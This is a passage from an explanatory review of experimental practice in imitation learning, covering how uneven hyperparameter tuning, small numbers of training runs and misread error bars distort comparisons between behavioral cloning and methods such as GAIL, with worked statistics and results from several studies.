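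BC's search covered six hyperparameters: the learning rate, weight decay, gradient clipping, dropout, network size, and whether the policy outputs a single action or a distribution. This included both of Li and colleagues' changes to BC, weight decay and a single-action output. Omi and colleagues scored each algorithm on a dataset by averaging the results of its best 25% of configurations, which favors methods that work over a wide range of settings. Separate runs with new seeds, using one strong configuration for each dataset, gave nearly the same ranking.

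Tuning changed how the algorithms ranked. Omi and colleagues compared their tuned policies on 49 datasets with results from the original authors' code, run with recommended or closely matching settings. The algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL before tuning and below it afterward.

BC was not part of that before-and-after comparison, so the evidence that it improved comes from its rankings. It often ranked near the bottom of earlier leaderboards but finished near the middle in JumpStart on the 57 continuous-control datasets. On 52 Atari games, it came second of five, behind BCP, a version of BC that trains only on the better trajectories and so needs recorded rewards to select them. The earlier leaderboards used related but not identical datasets, so tuning may not account for all of BC's rise.

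The next table gives interquartile means of the normalized scores. It includes ACT, the overall winner in continuous control. ACT is also a copying method, but it predicts a short sequence of actions at a time.

| Collection | Datasets | BC | BCP | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (locomotion and other control tasks) | 28 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
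| Kitchen (robot arm) | 3 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 2.13 |
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze (moving point in a maze) | 8 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Atari | 52 | 0.95 | 0.99 | not tested |

Scores can exceed 1 because Omi and colleagues set 1 to the average return in the dataset, and the demonstrator was not always skilled.

On the MuJoCo tasks, which include the locomotion benchmarks from the earlier papers, tuned BC does almost as well as the best method, but not in the mazes. On the two largest AntMaze datasets, BC scored only 0.004 and 0.007, even after hundreds of tuning trials. ACT, which also learns by copying and uses no reward, scored 0.80 and 0.75 on the same data, so most of the failure comes from using BC in its simplest form.

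### How many trials does a stable ranking need?

Omi and colleagues used their 200 trials to check what smaller budgets would have found. In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the budget even after the scores had nearly stopped rising. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving.

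The ranking in continuous control settles slowly, probably because the leading methods perform similarly and a small gain late in tuning can move one past another. Budgets of 20 and 30 trials, as in the two versions of Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's study, are then enough to reveal a large gap like the one on Ant with five trajectories, but less reliable for ordering methods that differ by a few percent.

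Algorithms perform much worse with no tuning at all. Omi and colleagues tested a popular software library's default settings for six algorithms, including BC, on 25 environments. The interquartile mean was 0.47, compared with 0.93 after full tuning. They also built better defaults for each algorithm by pooling the best 10% of trials from other environments and taking the median value of each hyperparameter. These settings reached 0.70 on environments not used to choose them, which is half the benefit of full tuning without any new trials. Published defaults of this kind would give BC some of the benefit of earlier tuning that GAIL already has.

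JumpStart also partly addresses the problem of unequal search spaces. In continuous control, the three most influential hyperparameters accounted for between 54% and 78% of the total association with performance, depending on the algorithm. A method with 18 hyperparameters is therefore not necessarily much harder to tune than one with 7. But the influential hyperparameters often changed from one dataset to the next, and they were not always the ones an experimenter would expect. For BCQ, the discount on later rewards mattered most, so tuning only the learning rate would have missed it.

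Extra seeds cannot replace this search, because repeating a badly chosen BC configuration ten times only gives a more precise estimate of that configuration's performance. Across all the trials, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

### Does the choice of tasks matter as much as the budget?

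Even when every method gets equal tuning, the choice of tasks can change which one wins. Omi and colleagues compared algorithms on thousands of random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets. The winner differed from the overall winner about 25% of the time with 10 datasets and about 15% of the time with 20. By searching through these subsets, they found a 12-dataset subset on which ACT came first, a 10-dataset subset on which Decision Transformer did, and another 12-dataset subset on which BCQ did. Each is about as large as the benchmarks in well-known papers. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used four tasks in their comparisons of BC and GAIL.

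Those four tasks are also very similar, since all are locomotion tasks with demonstrations from a trained agent. JumpStart's datasets come from five kinds of source: trained agents, humans, scripted controllers, cloned policies, and planners combined with trained agents. Omi and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the algorithm ranking from one source predicts the ranking from another. Kendall's τ is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged about 0.17, which, without ties, means that two sources agree on roughly 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Random groups of datasets of the same sizes agreed somewhat better, at about 0.26, so the source of the demonstrations affected the rankings beyond what the small number of datasets would explain.

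## How does an uneven or unreported search change the result?

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank gave every method 30 tuning trials. The papers that introduced GAIL, DAC and ValueDICE report no search for BC, so readers cannot check whether BC was tuned as much as the new methods. Readers can still estimate how large a gap extra tuning trials alone would produce and check which reported gaps are larger.

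### What 25 tries are worth

Suppose a method's normalized score varies between configurations according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an experimenter tries n random configurations and reports the best. The probability that all n scores fall below x is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single score does. With 25 tries, the best score has an even chance of lying above the 97.3rd percentile, because 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. The expected gain over a single try is the mean of the best score's distribution minus the mean of a single score.

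| Configurations tried | Expected gain of the best | Gain if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.15 |
| 25 | 1.97σ | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.25 |

If two methods have the same average score and a σ of 0.1, and a researcher runs the baseline once but tries 25 configurations of the new method, the best of those 25 will score about 0.20 higher than the baseline on average. That is a fifth of the distance between a random policy and the expert. On Ant with 11 trajectories, GAIL scored 0.06 higher than BC in Ho and Ermon's preprint. With this σ, two tries of GAIL against one of BC would be enough to produce that gap on average, even if the methods were equally good.

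Search budgets do not have to match exactly. Raising the number of tries from one to 25 adds 0.20, and raising it further to 100 adds only another 0.05. Most of the harm comes from giving baselines only one or two tries.

Equal budgets also favor the method whose scores vary more. When two methods have the same average score and get 25 tries each, the best score is about 0.20 higher for a method with σ = 0.2 than for one with σ = 0.1. Someone who can run 25 tries benefits from this difference, but someone who can run only one would see no difference on average.

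Real scores are often far from normally distributed. In the wide sweep by Orsini and colleagues, 90% of adversarial configurations finished training on Ant at 0.18 or less, but the 95th percentile was 0.56 and the 99th was 0.92. One randomly chosen configuration would usually score 0.18 or less, while 25 would have a 72% chance of including at least one score above 0.56. The gap between one try and 25 can therefore be much larger than in the example.

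### Better settings or a lucky seed?

The best of 25 tries may have better settings than the others, a luckier seed, or both. Suppose that settings alone produce a standard deviation of 0.08 and seeds alone produce 0.06. Variances add, so the total σ is 0.1 (0.08² + 0.06² = 0.1²). Each source contributes to the winner's expected lead of 0.20 in proportion to its variance:

- better settings contribute 64%, or about 0.13
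- luck contributes 36%, or about 0.07

If the researcher reruns the winning configuration on fresh seeds, the part of the lead that came from selecting on noise disappears, and the lead shrinks to about 0.13. The remaining lead is a real benefit of tuning, but it is not evidence for the new method, because the baseline would have gained the same 0.13 from 25 tries of its own. Removing this advantage requires a comparable search for the baseline.

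In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues call the part of a best score that is due to luck *maximization bias*. They point out that a researcher who tests 100 identical configurations instead of two will report a higher best score, even though the algorithm is the same. The bias can also inflate a baseline's score, which may lead the researcher to abandon a good idea.

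The usual remedy is to search with a few runs per configuration, then do many new runs of the configuration that scored best. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable start, but the new runs cannot correct a wrong choice in the search. If the choice was wrong, the narrow error bars from the new runs make the method's best performance seem more certain than the experiment supports. The procedure also tends to underestimate that performance.

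These mistakes can change rankings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson et al.) ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks, then drew from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned with fewer runs per setting. On Acrobot, a simple swinging task, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers with three runs per setting, 22% of those with 30, and 1% of those with 100.

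Repeating the whole search many times would show how much its outcome varies, but at great cost. With 25 configurations, 10 runs each and 100 repetitions, it would take 25,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a cheaper version that needs only 250:

1. Run each configuration 10 times.
2. For each configuration, draw 10 of its scores at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
3. Record the highest average.
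4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and report the mean and spread of the recorded values.

This captures the uncertainty about which configuration is best. But step 3 records the winning average, so some of the upward bias seems likely to remain unless the researcher also scores the winning configuration on separate runs.

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu found that settings can fit the particular seeds used in tuning, which is why final results need fresh seeds. They also found that papers rarely report which seeds were used for tuning. The result of a search can also vary widely from one repeat to the next. When they ran a random search for SAC on a pendulum task five times, tuning three hyperparameters with a budget of 10 full runs, the chosen configurations had an average cost of 401, with a standard deviation of 363. A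 single search of that size could therefore make the same algorithm look good or bad.

When the settings are fixed, choosing among seeds selects only on noise. If a researcher keeps the best five of 30 runs, and the scores are normally distributed, the expected average of those five is about 1.45 standard deviations above the true mean. Patterson and colleagues did this deliberately when they tried to reproduce the results in the paper that introduced SAC. Their averages and ranges moved much closer to the published ones, although they do not know how the original experimenters selected their runs.

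### Scores as a function of the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every budget up to the number of tries they made. The resulting curve needs no extra training, because the experimenter already has the scores from the search. If there are B scores in increasing order, the score in position j receives the weight

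(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ

for a budget of n tries. The expected best score is the weighted sum.

If five tries scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the weights for a budget of two are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the expected best score is 0.65. A paper that reports only 0.9 would overstate what someone with two tries should expect.

The formula assumes random search, since each try must be an independent draw. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that it also slightly underestimates the expected best result. This happens because the weights allow the same try to count twice in one imagined search. Without repeats, the expected best of two in the example is 0.68, and the expected best of all five is 0.90 instead of 0.79.

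The bias can reverse a ranking. In a simulation with 25 tries per method, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula put the wrong text classifier ahead for budgets of 20 to 25. They also found that nominal 95% confidence intervals from resampling contained the true value only about 70% of the time by a budget of 20, even with 50 tries to resample from. In a later comparison, the team that proposed the original formula still favored it because it had lower overall error and led to fewer wrong conclusions. The curves are least reliable near their right-hand end, where the budget approaches the number of tries made.

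Newer methods put better error bands on tuning curves. *Show Your Work with Confidence* introduced one in 2023, using examples from language models. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) compared two kinds of bands built from 48 tries. Bands that assume nothing about the distribution of scores became uninformative beyond a budget of eight tries, while bands based on a fitted model of the search extended past 48.

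The best method often depends on the budget. In one of Dodge and colleagues' examples, logistic regression classified film reviews better than a neural network when each had fewer than 10 tries, but the neural network did better with more. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed another group's Hopper results comparing BC with CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method.

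| Policies tested | BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | no data | 2,161 |
| 8 | no data | 2,391 |
| 30 | no data | 2,832 |

CQL was run with 30 configurations and BC with only three. A conventional table would list only the best scores, 2,832 for CQL and 2,179 for BC, and readers would conclude that CQL was 30% better. When both methods had three configurations, BC was ahead. These data don't show whether BC would have kept its lead if both had been given 30.

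Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own comparison, with equal searches, on building energy management, stock trading and an industrial control task. BC was again competitive when only a few policies could be tested. These experiments compare BC with offline reinforcement learning rather than IRL, but the same reasoning applies to any method tuned with a longer search than its baseline.

### What can readers conclude when the budgets differ?

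According to Dodge and colleagues, the conclusion stands if the winning method had the smaller tuning budget, because more tuning would only have helped it. If the winner had the larger budget, its win may be due to the method, the budget or both.

By this rule, BC's win on Reacher in the GAIL paper is stronger evidence than most of its losses. Ho and Ermon tried two extra settings for GAIL on this task and don't report doing the same for BC, yet BC stayed ahead. On the tasks where GAIL won, the tuning budgets are unknown, so the cause is unclear, although some of the gaps are close to 1 and would take a very large difference in tuning to explain.

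Readers need to know the budgets to apply the rule, and they often don't. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. About three quarters reported the best settings, which don't show how long it took to find them. Only 10% reported the number of trials, and 8% reported the ranges searched.

A reader can sometimes estimate an unreported number of tuning tries by running a random search and finding how many tries it takes to reach the published score. Dodge and colleagues did this for a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The new model needed about 20 tries to match its published score, while the simplest baseline needed about two to match its own. With a larger budget, every model beat its published score by a wide margin, and the best model changed with the budget. The estimate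 depends on the ranges searched, which the original paper had not reported, so it doesn't prove that the baselines had less tuning.

Incomplete reporting persists in imitation learning. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) introduced UfO, which learns from recorded states without the expert's actions. UfO averaged a normalized score of 1.020 on five tasks, while the best competing method averaged 1.005. The paper used an automated tool for its hyperparameter searches but doesn't report the number of trials or the ranges searched. It lists learning rates for each task only for UfO.

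If scores varied by just 0.01 between good configurations, taking the best of ten for one method and trying only one for the other would produce a gap of 0.015, the same as UfO's lead. The 10,000 "seeds" in the evaluation are test episodes, not training runs, so they cannot rule out uneven tuning as the cause of that lead.

UfO's lead over another rival, MAHALO, is much too large for this explanation. MAHALO scored 0.30, even though Gavenski and colleagues tried five values of one of its settings and kept the one with the highest true return. Their follow-up suggests that the problem was the training data, which no hyperparameter search would fix. On Hopper, MAHALO's return rose from 1,027 to 3,265 when they replaced purely random supplementary data with the mixture of random and partly skilled behavior it was designed for.

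*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), also on imitation learning, has a more careful design. For several tasks, it reports each method's expected performance after a fixed number of random tries. For another task, the experimenters tuned the learning rate on a competing method and used it for all methods, including their own, so any advantage from that choice went to the competitor.

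### How hard should researchers tune the baseline?

Patterson and colleagues also advise doing extra work on the baseline, even at the risk of giving it a small advantage, because researchers know their own algorithm far better and have usually spent months adjusting it.

A researcher needs only one working configuration to show that a new method can solve a task, but showing that BC cannot solve it takes a much wider search, because the researcher has to make it plausible that no reasonable configuration works. In practice, researchers usually put more effort into tuning the new method.

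Researchers can reduce the work of tuning by testing on a task where the baseline's inventors have already tuned it. Reusing a baseline's old settings on a new task can make it look weaker than it is. In one example, DQN performed poorly on a simulated lunar landing with settings from another task, and a new algorithm appeared much better. After retuning, DQN improved greatly and the new algorithm's advantage disappeared.

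Patterson and colleagues found a similar problem with a published result. The paper that introduced SAC had shown it well ahead of an older algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah. Patterson and colleagues gave DDPG tuned settings from a public collection and ran both algorithms 30 times. When neither began with a phase of random actions, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. That phase improved both algorithms. SAC's code included it in several examples, but the SAC paper did not mention it.

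They also warn against ever ranking methods by their best settings on each task, because this can favor settings that scored well by chance and hides how much tuning a method needs. So a BC score from one careful search is useful, but readers also need to know how much it falls when the search is shorter or uses a different selection rule.

### A hundred simulated practitioners

Hussenot and colleagues measured this for imitation learning by comparing BC, PWIL and a version of adversarial imitation close to DAC on nine tasks. Five were the standard locomotion tasks, and four used the Adroit robot hand: pen, door, hammer and "relocate", in which the hand moves an object to a target.

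For each method and task, they trained 100 random configurations with each of five seeds, or 13,500 agents in all. The two methods that practice in the environment had a million steps, and BC had 60,000 training updates. Hussenot and colleagues then simulated 100 practitioners for each method and task. Each one:

1. drew 25 of the 100 configurations at random
2. chose the best policy according to a given selection rule
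3. received the true return of that policy as the final score

In one version, the practitioner could also choose among 20 checkpoints from each run, which made 500 candidate policies.

When the practitioners used the true return to choose the configuration and decide when to stop training, all three methods, including BC, roughly matched or exceeded the expert on almost all tasks. So a paper that tunes only its new method by true return may report a large gap that would mostly disappear if BC were tuned the same way.

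Some policies scored well above the expert, including BC on the pen task. An algorithm that copies an expert should not do this, and Hussenot and colleagues consider it an artifact of the selection. Because practitioners normally cannot measure the true return, the team also tested several substitutes:

- **Action error:** the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states.
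- **State distance:** how far apart the states visited by the policy and by the expert are, measured as the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other.
- **Novelty:** the error of a network trained only on the expert's states, which tends to be high in unfamiliar states.
- **Learned return:** the total reward under the method's own learned reward, which BC does not have.

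State distance worked best for all three methods. When practitioners also used it to choose between the methods, they reached about the expert's level on average in both groups of tasks. But each method on its own scored much lower on the Adroit tasks than it did with selection by true return. Scores selected by true return can therefore greatly overstate what a method will achieve when nobody can measure the reward.

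Learned return was usually a worse selection criterion than action error. In adversarial imitation, the reward keeps changing during training, so total rewards from different runs may not be comparable. Action error tends to favor behavioral cloning (BC), which directly minimizes it. When practitioners used action error to choose between methods, they did about as well as with BC alone, even where another method was better.

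State distance has a practical drawback for BC users because it requires running each candidate policy in the environment. Researchers are still looking for better rules that avoid these runs, and *RACE* (2026) proposes one for choosing between checkpoints of a robot policy.

### What if the settings come from another task?

A practitioner could also tune on a task with a known reward and reuse the settings on another task. Hussenot and colleagues tested this on every pair of tasks. The table averages their results, weighting each task or pair equally.

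| Where the practitioners chose the settings | BC | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the test task | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| On a different task | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Adversarial imitation leads BC by 0.16 when both use settings chosen on the test task, but it falls behind when both use borrowed settings. When one method is tuned on the test task and the other uses borrowed settings, the tuned method leads, by 0.41 if it is adversarial imitation and by 0.33 if it is BC.

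Scores can depend heavily on which task is used to choose the settings. With settings chosen on Hopper, adversarial imitation scored 0.08 on the door task and 0.06 on Humanoid, while BC scored 1.01 and 0.45. With settings chosen on the relocation task, adversarial imitation scored 0.98 on the door task and 1.00 on HalfCheetah, but only 0.07 on Humanoid. Someone who tunes adversarial imitation on an easy task to save computation could wrongly conclude that it does not work on harder ones.

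BC's settings transferred well from the locomotion tasks to most of the hand tasks, but poorly from the hand tasks to the locomotion tasks. Hussenot and colleagues state the reverse in their text, but their matrix supports this reading, since each task's highest BC score comes from settings chosen on that task. They also found that choosing settings by state distance on the test task worked better than using settings tuned on other tasks, even when those included all the other tasks in the same group.

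### Which gaps survive tuning?

The scores with settings chosen on the test task show which differences remain after every method has had 25 tries.

| Task | BC | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Walker | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Door | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
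| Hammer | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Pen | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Relocate | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

BC scores lower here than in the comparison by true return, partly because Hussenot and colleagues used state distance to decide when to stop training. They used the true return only to choose the configuration.

If any score above 1 counts as matching the expert, BC is level with adversarial imitation on the door, hammer and pen tasks and scores about 0.1 lower on Ant, Hopper and Walker. A modest difference in tuning can create or hide a gap of 0.1, so a gap that small is weak evidence about the methods when the search budget is unreported.

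The gaps are much larger on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, where BC reached 0.55 and 0.65, while adversarial imitation and PWIL, which both practice in the environment, at least matched the expert. PWIL also outperformed BC in Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's 2023 comparison. On the relocation task, BC did best, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.58 for adversarial imitation and 0.27 for PWIL.

Even the large gaps hold only within the range of settings that Hussenot and colleagues searched. Spencer and colleagues' BC came close to the expert on HalfCheetah with 25 trajectories and 20 million training updates, compared with 11 trajectories and 60,000 updates in Hussenot and colleagues' search. Every BC configuration in that search stopped at 60,000 updates, so trying more configurations from the same range would not have shown whether longer training alone could bring BC close to the expert with 11 trajectories.

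## How many training runs does it take to tell two methods apart?

Hussenot and colleagues gave BC and adversarial imitation 25 tuning tries each and found that BC scored about 0.1 lower on Ant, Hopper and Walker. Uneven tuning can produce a gap of that size, but so can chance, because two runs with identical settings can end in very different policies. The number of runs needed depends on how much each method's results vary between runs and how small a gap the experimenter wants to detect.

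### What changes from run to run?

Scores in an imitation experiment vary for at least five reasons.

| Source of variation | BC | Adversarial imitation | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial network weights and order of the data | affects training | affects training of the policy and the discriminator | more training runs |
| Environment: starting states, random transitions | affects testing only | affects training and testing | more training runs and test episodes |
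| Which demonstrations the experimenter drew | affects training | affects training | new draws of demonstrations |
| Split into training and validation data | affects training and stopping | matters only if the method uses a split | new splits |
| Which test episodes came up | affects testing | affects testing | more test episodes |

Changing the seed varies only some of the sources of randomness. If five runs all learn from the same four trajectories, their spread leaves out the effect of drawing four different ones, which could be large with so few demonstrations. To measure the effect of one source, an experimenter has to vary it and hold the others fixed. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this for individual sources of randomness in reinforcement learning.

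### Why 50 test episodes do not replace a second run

*Let's Play Again* (2019), on agents that play Atari games, treats the variability of a single trained model as a separate matter from variability between training seeds. More test episodes reduce only the first kind. If σ₁ is the standard deviation between trained policies and σ₂ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy, the uncertainty in a method's average score is

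√(σ₁²/n + σ₂²/(nm)),

where n is the number of trained policies and m the number of test episodes for each. Suppose σ₁ is 0.2 and σ₂ is 0.3 on the normalized scale, and the experimenter can afford 50 test episodes in total.

| Trained policies | Episodes each | Uncertainty in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.08 |

With one policy, even a million episodes would leave the uncertainty at 0.20. The experimenter also couldn't estimate σ₁, so the result would look far more precise than it is. The locomotion scores in Ho and Ermon's preprint have this problem, because they seem to come from 50 episodes of a single policy.

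### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that five runs can be misleading. They trained agents on HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ho and Ermon had used inside GAIL, changing only the seed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation between runs, gave a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two methods were equal.

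This experiment shows that such an error can happen, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance alone. Henderson and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they chose their split.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) first showed that two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah could differ with a p-value of 0.031. To measure how often such false positives occur, they drew many random pairs of groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted how often a test found a difference. A test at the 5% level should do so 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, gave false positives slightly more often. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling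 the runs, gave them about 10% of the time.

Small samples can also hide real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant under Welch's test. They calculated that the test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five runs each and 19% of the time with ten. When they used ten runs each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

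### Working out the number of runs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap, and experimenters usually aim for 80%. Suppose each method has n runs, with a standard deviation of σ between runs, and the true gap is δ.

1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
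3. The observed difference passes that threshold 80% of the time if the true gap is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs per method.

With σ = 0.2, detecting a gap of 0.2 takes about 16 runs per method. Detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 63, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs required.

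The formula treats σ as known, but experimenters have to estimate it from the same few runs. Correcting for this adds about one run per method, bringing the totals to 17 and 64, and slightly more when the formula gives a very small number. For a gap of 0.5, the formula gives three runs and the correction raises this to four.

A σ of 0.2 is plausible for BC. In Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's 2023 comparison, the 95% interval for BC on Hopper with 25 trajectories was about ±369 over ten runs. If that is an ordinary t interval, σ is about 500, or roughly 0.15 of the expert's return of about 3,500.

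The next table gives the smallest gap detectable with 80% power for a given number of runs, including the small-sample correction.

| Runs per method | Smallest detectable gap | If σ = 0.2 | Imitation studies with this many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7σ | 1.13 | Park and Levine, for most results |
| 5 | 2.0σ | 0.40 | Fu and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| 10 | 1.3σ | 0.26 | Kostrikov and colleagues; Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank in 2023 |
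| 20 | 0.9σ | 0.18 | Villin and colleagues |

A study with five runs per method can therefore easily miss a gap of 0.2 on a single task. If it reports "no significant difference", that is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

When the methods vary by different amounts, the calculation uses the average of their two variances. For example, if σ is 0.05 for GAIL and 0.2 for BC, a gap of 0.1 needs about 34 runs of each instead of 63. An experimenter can reduce the total further by giving more of the runs to the method that varies more, in this case BC, which also takes less compute to train.

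### Why the estimate is often too low

Experimenters often estimate σ from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues warn that an estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, a 40% error would lead someone to plan seven runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

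Rare failures are an even harder problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes DQN on a simple navigation task, where about 5% of runs end with very low scores. Ten runs have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no such failure. When they include none, the estimated average is too high and the estimated spread is too small, so the error bars are too narrow and centered too high. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 for an accurate average.

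The two guides recommend different tests. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the bootstrap in most cases because scores are often far from normally distributed. Neither method can account for a type of failure that never occurred in the sample.

Testing on several tasks makes a false positive more likely. With nine tasks and a separate 5% test on each, two equal methods have a 37% chance of differing "significantly" on at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This raises the constant in the formula from 15.7 to about 26, so each method needs about two thirds more runs.

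### Three kinds of error bar

Papers print numbers after a ± sign that can mean very different things.

- The *standard deviation* describes how much individual runs differ. It settles near a fixed value as runs accumulate.
- The *standard error* is the standard deviation divided by √n. It describes the uncertainty in the average and shrinks toward zero with more runs.
- A *95% confidence interval* is a range built so that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges would contain the true average. For roughly normal scores, it extends a certain number of standard errors to each side: 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten.

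Suppose BC scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 in five runs, and a reward-learning method scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.8.

| Error bar | Size | BC | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | ±0.22 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 1.02 |
| Standard error | ±0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 95% confidence interval | ±0.28 | 0.32 to 0.88 | 0.52 to 1.08 |

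If the graph shows standard errors, the error bars only just touch and the reward-learning method seems clearly better. If it shows confidence intervals, the bars overlap by more than half their length. A t-test on these scores gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the data are compatible with the two methods performing equally well.

Henderson and colleagues report standard errors over five runs in their tables. One entry for TRPO on Hopper is 2,674 ± 227, and the 95% confidence interval would be about ±630. Readers who mistake the standard error for the confidence interval will think the result almost three times as precise as it is.

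If two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, the difference between the methods is significant, but it can also be significant when the intervals overlap slightly, so overlap doesn't prove that the methods are equal. An interval for the difference avoids this problem and shows how large the gap might be. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments on Walker, the algorithm ACKTR averaged 44% more than DDPG, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

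### When does pairing help?

An experimenter can sometimes get the same precision from fewer runs by *pairing* them. Each pair runs both methods under the same conditions, and the analysis uses the difference between their results. If a set of demonstrations is unusually helpful, for example, both methods benefit, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the two methods' scores across pairs. When both methods have the same σ, the number of pairs needed is

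n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/δ)².

For σ = 0.2 and a gap of 0.1, the comparison needs 63 pairs of runs with no correlation, 32 with ρ = 0.5 and 7 with ρ = 0.9. The small-sample correction adds about two pairs to each number.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured the effect of pairing outside imitation learning, in a simulated economy with 100 households. It compared a learned tax policy with a version that could also pay a basic income, using 22 shared seeds. Correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one of the training objectives, pairing the 44 runs narrowed the interval for the effect on output per person to about a tenth of its unpaired width.

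A shared seed is unlikely to help as much in comparing BC and GAIL. Sharma's two policies differed by one component, but BC and GAIL train differently and use random numbers in a different order, so the same seed may give them nothing in common. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem for two networks of different sizes and suggests separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that both agents at least start from the same states.

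In imitation experiments, pairing runs by their demonstrations is more promising. An experimenter can draw ten different sets of four trajectories and train both methods on each set. The comparison then also covers variation between sets, which changing only the seed would miss. Pairing by task works similarly, since a hard task tends to lower both scores, but a comparison on only a few tasks provides little evidence about other tasks.

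If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't make the estimate more precise, and it slightly weakens the test because five pairs supply only five differences from which to estimate the spread. If the correlation is negative, perhaps because demonstrations that help one method hurt the other, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

### How much do runs vary in recent experiments?

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and tracked the 95% confidence interval as they added seeds. The interval's half-width, the number after the ± sign, averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In safe reinforcement learning, agents have to earn reward while limiting harms such as collisions. They do not learn from demonstrations, so these figures are only a rough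 guide for imitation learning.

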